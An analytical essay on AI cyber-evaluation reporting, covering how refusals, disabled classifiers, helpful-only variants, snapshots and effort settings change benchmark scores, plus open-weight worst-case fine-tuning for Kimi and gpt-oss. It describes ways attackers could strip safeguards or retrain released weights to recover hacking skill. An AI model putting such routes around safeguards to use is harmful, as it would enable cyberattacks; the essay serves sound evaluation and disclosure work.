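The name GPT-5.5-Cyber has referred to two systems. OpenAI released a preview on 7 May 2026, saying it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. On 22 June, OpenAI replaced the preview with a full version, which its *Daybreak* (2026) describes as both more permissive and more capable than GPT-5.5.

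| Benchmark | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber (June) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 |

The ExploitGym gap, about 122 extra exploits on 898 tasks, is too large to be luck, but refusals could explain it. If GPT-5.5 refused at least 14% of the tasks, an equally skilled version that never refused might have scored 39.5%. OpenAI gives no refusal count for either model and doesn't specify which safeguards were on. The outer filters were presumably off or relaxed, since OpenAI's models complete very little exploit writing with ordinary access, but GPT-5.5 may still have refused some tasks as it was trained to.

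OpenAI left the preview out of the June comparison. The preview was roughly GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals and little extra skill, so its ExploitGym score would have shown how much of the gap came from refusals alone. I think some of the gap probably comes from greater skill, because OpenAI set out to improve it, but the published scores don't show how much.

Even GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses many requests. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as building exploit chains or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters, so nearly all of Sol's refusals on these requests must have come from its training. OpenAI chose the requests because they were risky, and refusal rates on ordinary benchmarks are probably lower. But a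 GPT-5.5-Cyber score can still include refusals, so it isn't a helpful-only result.

Specialised training does not improve every cyber skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on another vulnerability discovery test that also graded the written report, and OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also scored higher on ExploitBench when each model had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Testers would have to run both models to find out the most this family can do.

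### Which version the charts show

The Decoder's table of the June results lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber separately, as OpenAI does. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, above GPT-5.5 but below GPT-5.5-Cyber, so dropping the suffix from GPT-5.5-Cyber would wrongly put GPT-5.5 ahead of Mythos 5. The order may not mean much, though, since Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because its instructions don't make it clear that the model has to use the flaw it was given.

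Epoch also added a GPT-5.5-Cyber score to its own CyberGym data, again under a separate name. It published the analysis on 11 June, eleven days before the full version came out, so the score is almost certainly the preview's. Anyone who looks it up now could easily assume it belongs to the later, more capable model.

The Decoder's caption on AISI's chart for The Last Ones has GPT-5.5-Cyber where AISI's text has GPT-5.5, a discrepancy that is harder to explain. The Decoder's image description also uses GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the body of the article and its caption for another AISI chart use GPT-5.5. The writer may have had the Cyber name in mind, since the article later mentions OpenAI's talks with the EU about access to that model. On a later page about Daybreak, OpenAI credits GPT-5.5 with 2 completions in 10 attempts, not the 3 that AISI reported in May. The 3 may have belonged to another variant,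 but it is just as plausible that OpenAI kept using AISI's April figure.

I think a mistake in the caption is more likely. If the label is correct, AISI probably tested the preview, since the full version was more than a month away. The extra completion would then be weak evidence, because OpenAI had not trained the preview to be much better at hacking.

### Estimating what an attacker could make of a model

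Normally, only a closed model's developer decides which variants exist, but anyone with the computing power and expertise can make a new variant of an open-weight model. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and that the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released.

Whether a model's weights are open affects what a test of the released version can establish. Accessible capability is usually lower than underlying capability for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it is at least as high, and further training can raise it. For an open-weight model, the released version's score is therefore a minimum, and finding a plausible maximum means trying to build the variant an attacker would want.

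OpenAI fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss towards cyber work before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that other developers had estimated the risk of open releases by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, even though a determined attacker would modify the model. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one as good from scratch.

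The team made two versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. One almost never refused, and the other was trained to be as good as possible at capture-the-flag exercises. They tested the models on professional-level exercises kept out of training and on five small cyber ranges. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, using its ordinary production version because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

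The cyber training helped very little. The specialised version scored slightly higher on the professional exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the ranges, all the models scored zero without hints. Other ways of improving gpt-oss's performance, such as having it choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75% on the professional set.

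Wallace and colleagues convincingly explain the small effect. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, or giving up on a promising approach too early, and training on more hacking exercises did not fix these problems.

Refusals did matter on one set of biology questions in the same study. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline.

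OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's High risk level in cybersecurity or biology. For an open release, that finding is much more useful than a low score for the unmodified model. But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their estimate of the model's capability may be too low. Their training set was fairly small and contained no real zero-days, and their agents had only basic tools and no helper agents. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models they compared it with in biology, so they probably underestimated those models' worst case.

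Even this study tested a near-final checkpoint, not the version released to the public. The researchers consider the two similar in capability, but warn that their figures are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the released version.

I would not assume that fine-tuning adds as little to newer models as it did to gpt-oss, since the explanation for that small gain depends on gpt-oss being a weak agent. A model that already manages its time and tools well might gain more from practice at hacking, because a larger share of its failures would come from a lack of security knowledge.

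Several newer assessments of open-weight models have tested them largely as published. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, gives one CVE-Bench score for each model name, including 50.5% for Kimi and 42.2% for gpt-oss, and lists no fine-tuned versions. In its July 2026 study of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI got around DeepSeek's occasional refusals by repeating the task. AISI made no other special effort to draw out the models' abilities, so it thinks its results are slightly too low. "Slightly" seems fair for what better prompts and tools would add, but AISI had no fine-tuned version to check this against.

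### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, released their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

UK AISI and CAISI don't name a snapshot, an effort setting or the company that ran the model for them, but they say the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited which tests they could run. They most likely tested a hosted copy of K3 as Moonshot offered it in July. The Decoder reported that Moonshot published the weights. These may well be identical to the hosted ones, but the assessment doesn't establish this. The institutes updated their page on 12 August without adding a test of the downloaded model. AISI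 had also announced in July that it would run its usual open-weight tests on K3 once the weights were out, so it evidently didn't consider the joint assessment final.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, flaws taken as far as running arbitrary code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

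K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it was well behind the leading US models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model.

The institutes ran the US models with the outer safeguards disabled. K3 had its own safeguards on, but these did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the comparison is reasonable for underlying capability. It is much less informative about what the public could obtain, because anyone could get K3's full performance, while ordinary users of the US models met filters that the institutes had switched off. The gap in accessible capability must have been smaller than the one in the table, and K3 may have been ahead on some tasks.

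The assessment also could not establish an upper limit on the capabilities others might develop in K3 once they had the weights. Moonshot itself soon showed how capable the model could be.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit flaws rising steadily with the extra training, and traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. Maier takes this to mean that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both the data and the exercises but kept the general coding tasks.

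Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts. In Moonshot's in-house test, the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to run code of its own choosing, with the software's usual protections on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for K3 and for a rival open-weight model.

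| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The model that people can download scored 81%, while the 90.5% came from a version that Moonshot used for comparison, so the cuts did not make an existing public model weaker. Users who moved from K3 to K3.1 Pro got a model that was far better at cyberattacks. The improvement over K3 would have been 57 points without the cuts, which removed about a sixth of it.

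Even that sixth is uncertain. As the last column shows, all four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, though a multiple of 21 would also fit. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about two-thirds of the time (p ≈ 0.66), and Moonshot would have needed roughly a hundred tasks for a gap of 9.5 points to be statistically significant. The improvement over K3 is much better supported (p ≈ 0.004). Removing security material may well reduce hacking skill, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much.

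The true effect could also be larger than 9.5 points, because allowing three attempts per task pushes strong models towards the top of the scale, where differences shrink. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, scores of 81% and 90.5% would correspond to about 43% and 54% on a single attempt.

Moonshot justifies the release by saying that it does not want open weights to extend what any AI can do in hacking, and it reports that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier considers this a serious argument but points out that outsiders can't check a comparison made on an internal test. The test may also be easier than the public ones, since K3 solved a third of it but never managed to run arbitrary code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The two tests use different software and rules, so the 81% can't be compared with an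 ExploitBench score.

Publishing the weights also lets others try to undo the cuts by training the model on security material again. They might not need much, since K3.1 Pro already exploits most of the flaws in Moonshot's test. The 90.5% is a rough guide to what they could recover, but they might exceed it, because Moonshot's comparison version learned its skill from a broad mix of training, whereas an attacker could train for hacking alone. However, few attackers could afford to train a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. A worst-case study like the one OpenAI did for gpt-oss would help show which of these factors matters more.

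AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on harder ranges. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges and that neither completed AISI's hardest one. This fits Moonshot's claim to be some months behind the leading closed models, since Mythos 5 dates from June. But the public never had unfiltered access to Mythos 5. By November, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that performed about as well on those ranges, and train it further.

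## What published reports and reporting rules say about the variant

Moonshot made clear which version of Kimi K3.1 Pro it released and which it trained only for comparison, so anyone who quotes the 90.5% can check that it belongs to a model the public can't download. Many cyber results come with much less information. The most detailed public rules on what a developer should disclose are in STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for biology by McCaslin and colleagues.

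### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its criteria fall into six groups, from the threat behind a test to the developer's interpretation of the result. Most criteria have a minimum level and a stricter level for full credit. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for accurately describing a badly chosen variant.

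Most of the five facts fall under one group, elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show what it can do.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any is identical to the deployed one, and whether each had all of its safeguards or fewer | If testers used only earlier or alternative versions, an estimate of how their capability differs from the deployed model's |
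| Safeguards | Which ones were active in each evaluation, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the result |
| Elicitation methods | Prompts, sampling, tools, supporting software and any fine-tuning for the test | Much more detail, including the fine-tuning data and any limits on time or tokens |

A developer may describe its versions once for the whole report, but it has to label each evaluation with the version tested. Such a label in the GPT-5.5 card would have shown which of the two checkpoints produced AISI's scores.

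Some familiar phrases would not meet STREAM's minimum. "Representative launch checkpoint" would fail because STREAM requires the developer to specify whether the tested and launched versions are identical. "Without safeguards" would also fail, because STREAM treats safety fine-tuning and content classifiers as separate safeguards and the phrase leaves unclear which were absent.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the rule with an imaginary model, Apex 2.7. Their sample text lists a near-final version from before mitigation and a final version from after it. Each has a short label and a timestamp accurate to the second, and the text describes the final version as "identical to the version publicly released on 1/20/2025". The sample is very detailed, but its date formats are inconsistent. The final version's date, 15/12/2024, puts the day first, while the release date puts the month first.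 The near-final version's date, 1/11/2024, could therefore mean 1 November or 11 January, so the two versions could be six weeks or eleven months apart.

The full-credit rule on earlier versions is harder to satisfy well because there is no established way to measure how much two snapshots differ in capability. McCaslin and colleagues accept whatever method the tester finds most reasonable. A developer could run both versions on a benchmark that isn't saturated, or describe how much training came between them and its probable effect. Even a brief verbal description is acceptable, so OpenAI's remark that SecureBio's GPT-5.5 checkpoints differed "slightly" from the deployed model might pass.

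A benchmark comparison would be more convincing, but it needs many tasks. If a developer runs each version once on 200 tasks and both solve about half, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly ±10 points. The margin shrinks if the two versions tend to solve the same tasks. Finding no difference on such a test would rule out a 30-point gap like the one the two Mythos Preview snapshots seemed to show on The Last Ones (30% versus 60%), but it wouldn't rule out a 5-point gap.

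Another criterion is that developers report results under different test conditions, such as with more or fewer safeguards, or state that they ran no such tests. In the sample table for Apex, which uses invented numbers, the final model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra supporting software, a higher resource limit and the best of five attempts. The layout would suit cyber results because each row gives the variant and the conditions beside the score.

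Developers may also choose whichever variant gives the most convenient result. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tested several variants to fit a particular benchmark of ordinary capabilities, and they think something similar could happen in safety testing. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the convenient variant would be the one with the lowest score. A developer that had to name that variant would find it harder to present it as the released model.

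### What a cyber edition would have to add

McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity, though they don't appear to have published a cyber edition. Most of the wording would carry over, with some additions for hacking tests.

STREAM asks whether a tested version had "the full deployment set" of safeguards, which assumes that there is only one set. Astra has several, depending on the account. A cyber edition of STREAM would have to ask which users' access the test reproduced. It would also have to ask which model answered, because when Anthropic's classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead.

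Reports also need a separate entry for reasoning effort. The closest item in STREAM is the limit on time or tokens, which developers have to disclose only for full credit. A developer could therefore meet the minimum without disclosing whether the model ran at its lowest or highest effort level.

Reports that describe a model as "helpful-only" should also name the subject the term covers. For its biology tests, SecureBio received a version of Astra that OpenAI calls "bio-railfree (helpful-only)". The name suggests that OpenAI had removed the refusals for biology and perhaps no others, so the same version might still decline to write an exploit. A cyber report should therefore specify that its helpful-only model doesn't refuse hacking requests.

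A developer could report all of this in a few sentences, as in this example for an imaginary model: "We tested the snapshot of 3 March, which is identical to the released model, at maximum effort. It had its trained refusals and no extra cyber training. We switched the cyber classifiers off, and the model refused 4 of the 60 tasks." If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body such as AISI and printing that body's statement in the report.

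### The Astra card

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its framework, so the cyber results matter more than those in any earlier card.

OpenAI describes the versions of the tests in detail. It used the May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro and replaced the public grader, which it had found too inaccurate. It used an updated edition of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and has 869 challenges, compared with the 898 Epoch AI had counted. It also explains a small change to ExploitBench's scoring that raises results slightly. But the cyber section doesn't specify which snapshot of Astra was tested, whether the model had its trained refusals, or whether the classifiers were on.

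OpenAI gives more detail about the variant in other parts of the card. It says it tested how safely Astra answers difficult requests "without system-level safeguards" and ran its own jailbreak tests directly on the model, without the protections used in production. For the biology tests related to the Critical threshold, it reports scores from a helpful-only version. The summary of SecureBio's work is even more detailed. It lists a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two safeguarded configurations, notes that the classifiers were off for the capability tests, and specifies which checkpoint produced one set of scores.

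The biology sections have flaws too. OpenAI refers several times to "a new helpful-only model" without dating it or explaining what it replaced. For one protein test, where the ordinary Astra scored higher than the helpful-only version, OpenAI puts only the higher score in the table. If it also reported only the higher score for the next test, where the helpful-only version did better, the two neighbouring tables give scores for different variants under the name Astra.

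OpenAI also mentions that some "interim model checkpoints" worked out the answer format of a biology test from a variable name. OpenAI must therefore have run at least some evaluations on several snapshots of Astra during training, which makes it more important to know which snapshot the cyber scores came from.

### What readers can work out for themselves

Readers can infer that Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench came from a run with at least some of its safeguards off. A later section of OpenAI's card, on tests of the model together with its safeguards, reports that previously known cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on the same benchmark. But readers can't tell from this whether OpenAI also used a version with fewer trained refusals. Loosening the outer safeguards might have been enough to stop Astra from refusing, since it completes 92% of exploit-writing tasks with Daybreak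 Blue.

Which variant was tested hardly matters for ExploitBench, because a model that scores 100% can't have lost any points to refusals. It matters more for Irregular's tests, where OpenAI gives no information about the variant. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Any of the 140 failures could be due to refusals, though probably few are, since Astra attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases in the same test. The card doesn't give a count of refusals.

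In another set of Irregular's exercises, Astra averaged 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evasion (avoiding detection). The lower evasion score could reflect a real weakness. It could also reflect refusals, because OpenAI has blocked stealth tasks even for vetted users, and a model with its ordinary training might decline some of these exercises. In that case, an attacker who got around the refusals might evade detection better than the score suggests.

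The missing details also make it hard to reconcile two findings about hardened targets. OpenAI's experts report that Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two teams presumably attacked different software and may have defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI also gave Astra web access, Ultra effort and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access and at an effort level that the card doesn't give. If Irregular used a single agent at an ordinary setting, the findings are easy to reconcile. If it also used Ultra, they would suggest that Astra's success depends heavily on the target.

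Refusals raise a similar problem in biology, but there the card gives enough figures to check their effect. OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra, apparently on the same virology questions. OpenAI reports 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct, which implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio reports 57.8% and excludes refused questions. If OpenAI had done the same, its score would have been 55.8 ÷ 0.927, or about 60.2%. The remaining gap of 2.4 points is less than one standard error for a test of 322 questions. The two results are therefore consistent, although a reader who compared 63.1% with 57.8% might think they weren't.

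### The five facts in recent publications

AISI disclosed more about its December tests of the Astra models than it had about Mythos Preview in April. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that testers disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results therefore "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". That statement would prevent the most common misreading, which is that any subscriber could get the same results.

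The table grades that abstract, AISI's April post, three parts of the Astra card and the CyScenarioBench comparison that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2. The SecureBio row covers biology and is there for contrast. The entries count only explicit statements, even though a reader can often guess more, for example that a model sold under a general name had no special cyber training.

| Publication | Snapshot | Refusal training | Outer safeguards | Effort | Specialised training |
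|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra card, the developer's own cyber tests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated | Not stated |
| Astra card, Irregular's cyber tests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Astra card, SecureBio's biology tests | Partly stated | Stated | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mythos 5.2 page, CyScenarioBench row | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated |
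| AISI, April post on Mythos Preview | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated | Not stated |
| AISI, December abstract on Zero Energy | Not stated | Not stated | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row is a harsh test because an abstract has little room for detail, and AISI's full report may give the snapshot and effort level. AISI's entry under outer safeguards is slightly generous. "Cyber safeguards disabled" most naturally refers to classifiers, which a developer can switch off, but it could also include trained refusals. AISI's wording for the July tests, "without cyber classifiers", avoids this ambiguity.

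None of the cyber rows identifies the snapshot, although this is probably the easiest of the five facts to provide. The developer already knows which file it tested and would only have to print a date. It would take even less work to state a general rule, as Anthropic does, that the developer tests the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. One such statement covers every table, provided that the developer marks the exceptions.

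Other publications include facts missing from these. For example, Meta's report on Code World Model gives the reasoning levels, and Moonshot described the differences in training for K3.1 Pro. Since each fact already appears in someone's cyber reporting, it is hard to argue that any of them is impractical to publish.

OpenAI's product announcements also explain the difference between variants well. Its August announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber separates outer filters, trained refusals and extra training. With only a few changes, that description would work as a note under a table of scores.

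### One rule for effort, and several editions of a card

When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, it explained in two sentences which reasoning effort it used in its tests. It ran safety tests at the lowest setting in use, because that covers the vast majority of usage, and capability tests at maximum effort, to get an upper bound. Both choices are reasonable, and readers can tell which setting produced each score.

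Under this rule, the refusal rate from the safety tests and the score from the capability tests come from different effort levels, so readers can't reliably combine them to estimate, for instance, what ordinary users can get. Longer reasoning might lead a model to recognise more harmful requests and refuse them, or to produce a justification for complying. If a model refused 10% of requests at the lowest setting, readers could not assume that it also refused 10% of the tasks in a maximum-effort cyber test.

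System cards come in several versions, which makes them harder to cite. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when it was limiting the models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. A card for the wider release followed in July, and then the August update. "The GPT-5.6 system card" could refer to more than one of these, and the models people could use changed between versions.

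Edits to a single card can have the same effect. By the end of September, OpenAI had recorded changes to the Astra card on three dates. It corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding an error in its test setup. It also added an appendix with Astra's scores on updated versions of some alignment tests, so the card now contains two sets of results for the same model. OpenAI logs these changes openly, but anyone quoting a score should still give the date of the edition.

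OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, now separates the cyber evaluations that inform the company's risk rating from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers with limited time, who can start with the evaluations behind the rating, where a mistake about which variant was tested could affect how well OpenAI protects the model.

### SecureBio's account of GPT-6.2 Astra

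The clearest recent description of variants comes from another biology test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says its testers had several variants built on the same checkpoint. In one, OpenAI had disabled the biological classifiers around the model. A "railfree" variant, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards in the model or around it. Others had the full production safeguards.

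SecureBio also reports that it received access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. These dates show that the preliminary findings can't describe the updated launch candidates, which arrived a week later.

The results show why such detail is worth having. One test measures whether a model will help someone evade biosecurity screening.

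| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Response to the screening-evasion requests |
|---|---|
| Early variant, classifiers off | Rarely refused |
| Updated variant, classifiers off | Refused every request |
| All variants with production safeguards | Refused throughout |

All three rows describe systems called GPT-6.2 Astra, and SecureBio tested them within three weeks. A report that gave only the model's name could accurately have stated either that the model rarely refused such requests or that it always did. SecureBio tested the model with the outer classifiers off and found that it had largely stopped refusing. Testing only the production configuration would have missed this problem, because the classifiers blocked the requests that the model did not refuse. OpenAI supplied the updated variant after SecureBio reported the problem.

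The phrase "same underlying model checkpoint" is a little puzzling. If the weights were identical, something else, perhaps different instructions, must have made the updated variant refuse. The two variants would not share a checkpoint if OpenAI had trained the model further. Even a careful description like this one would be clearer with a snapshot date for each variant.

A cyber tester with the same kind of access could report the same facts about classifiers, trained refusals and dates in about as many words, since nothing in this account is specific to biology.

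### How reporting has changed since early 2025

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues surveyed what the leading developers disclosed about their models before and after mitigation. OpenAI did best, because its o1 system card gave scores for both versions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Anthropic reported whether its low-refusal Claude models had crossed certain danger thresholds but published no results for the safeguarded versions.

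Google, by contrast, tested Gemini 1.5 only after mitigation. It reported that the model refused more often than earlier models but gave no refusal rate. Bowen and colleagues found the lack of pre-mitigation testing especially worrying because Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, so anyone could have removed the refusals. Meta's public disclosure on weapons risks from Llama 3.1 was a single sentence reporting no meaningful uplift for malicious actors, which could have described the model before or after mitigation. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for V3, and Alibaba published only a cursory one for Qwen-2.

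Outside testers had even less access. According to Bowen and colleagues, these testers mostly evaluated safeguarded models through the same kind of interface that customers use, perhaps because they couldn't get anything else. When AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, assessed four leading models in 2024, its published findings didn't name them.

By 2026, AISI, CAISI and SecureBio had all received variants with fewer refusals than the released models. The testers also name the models. They can now measure underlying capability far better than in 2024, when a refusal often ended the test.

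Reporting on cyber tests has improved less than access to the models has. Reports still use the undefined labels that Bowen and colleagues complained about, and the cyber section of the Astra card doesn't identify the variant at all. Among Chinese developers, Moonshot has gone further than DeepSeek and Alibaba had in 2025.

The comparison over time is only approximate. The 2025 survey mainly covered weapons of mass destruction, and its criterion was whether developers had tested both versions of a model. A developer could meet that criterion without reporting a snapshot or an effort level, or miss it despite fully describing the only variant it tested.

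A later study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), used STREAM to compare OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed published that spring. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. The same is true of the cyber publications from 2026, and this suggests that developers could improve their reports a good deal just by copying each other.

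### What laws and official codes require

Bowen and colleagues wanted governments to require developers to disclose results from before and after mitigation. They proposed that developers give full results to approved government bodies and publish at least whether a model had crossed each danger threshold. A report on thresholds still needs to name the variant tested, because a model can stay below a threshold just by refusing to answer the questions.

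California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from causing or enabling critical harms. It did not explicitly require tests before and after mitigation, but a board created by the bill might have added this to its guidance.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't explicitly require both tests either. It leaves many of the details to a Code of Practice, which was still in draft when Bowen and colleagues wrote. Measure 5.2 of the second draft would have had developers compare a model's assessed risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". The draft also called for separate evaluations of what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests.

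Measure 5.2 would have addressed the facts about refusals and outer safeguards only loosely. It requires a comparison of assessed risk, which is a judgement, so a developer might have satisfied it with a paragraph of argument and no scores. The quoted wording also does not require the developer to identify a snapshot or an effort setting, so two companies could both have complied while testing very different systems.

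Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop the requirement. The final Code followed in July 2025, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law after the survey, so neither the second draft nor the vetoed bill is evidence of what developers must do today. Anyone checking the newer texts should look separately for a duty to test a model with and without its safeguards and a duty to identify the exact version behind each result, because Measure 5.2 is worded to require the first without the second.

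## What a reader can conclude when the variant is not named

News of a cyber score usually leads to a conclusion about attackers. A model takes over a simulated company network in a test, and people infer that criminals could use it to take over real ones. That inference has three premises:

1. A tested system reached a certain score.
2. The tested system matches what attackers can use, or differs from it in a known direction.
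3. The test conditions resemble those of a real attack.

If all three conditions hold, the score is a rough estimate of what attackers can do, or a lower or upper bound if the systems differ.

A reader who knows how the tested model differs from the one an attacker would use can still learn something from the score. If testers switch off filters that an attacker would face, the score is a maximum for that attacker. If they test an early snapshot that the developer later improves, it is a minimum for the improved model. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that its cyber comparison describes the model "operating without safeguards", so ordinary customers probably get less cyber capability than the comparison shows.

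When a report gives only the model's name, readers can't check the second premise, and the unreported differences could make the score too high or too low. Suppose testers used an early snapshot with the filters off and the model scored 40%. For an ordinary user of the released model, the early snapshot makes that figure too low and the missing filters make it too high. A reader who knows neither fact can't tell whether 40% is a maximum, a minimum or neither. The score is then no reason to think attackers can do about that much, though they may be able to.

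When the variant is not named, a success still shows that the developer has at least one system capable of the task, provided the model didn't cheat. A failure shows much less, because the model may have refused, run out of tokens or missed some later training. Defenders can often act on knowing only that a capable system exists. In April, AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, partly because it expected other models to match Mythos Preview, and that advice was sound whichever variant it had tested.

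A ranking of two models can also be valid if the tester treated both the same way. If the filters were off for both, neither score reflects what an ordinary user would get, but the order may still be right for people who get around the filters.

### When the test is easier than the target

Even a perfect description of the variant would not support the third premise, because AISI's ranges had no active defenders and the agents started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

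Failed attempts also carry no penalty in these tests. A model that completes a range 30% of the time fails on average between two and three times before its first success. On a defended network, any of those failures could alert the defenders and end the attack.

Other results for GPT-5.5 suggest that staying hidden was one of its weaker skills. In Irregular's single-skill exercises, it averaged 98% on simulated network attacks, 92% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 54% on evasion, though some of the evasion failures may have been refusals. Irregular also named operational security (the precautions attackers take to avoid exposure) as a limit on what the model could do in the real world. One of OpenAI's range scenarios includes a defence that temporarily locks the agent out if it sets off too many alarms at once. GPT-5.5 passed this scenario, but passing required only one success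 in 16 trials.

Real software can be a harder target than benchmark software because people have already searched it for flaws. According to Epoch AI, the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, reported that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

Tests can also restrict a model more than a real attacker would. AISI's agents worked alone and had to stop at 100 million tokens, when their performance was still improving. A criminal group could use more tokens and have a skilled person redirect the model when it got stuck. AISI acknowledged in May that its evidence doesn't show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

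### Which variant to test for which attacker

The second premise also depends on who the attacker is. The table assumes that the testers otherwise used the released snapshot.

| Attacker | Most informative variant | Direction of error if testers used another |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account holder | The deployed version with its refusals and filters on, at an effort setting the account offers | Too high if the filters were off or the model refused less |
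| A vetted user who turns to misuse | The version that vetted users get, with their looser safeguards | Too low from the ordinary version; too high from a helpful-only model if vetted users still meet refusals |
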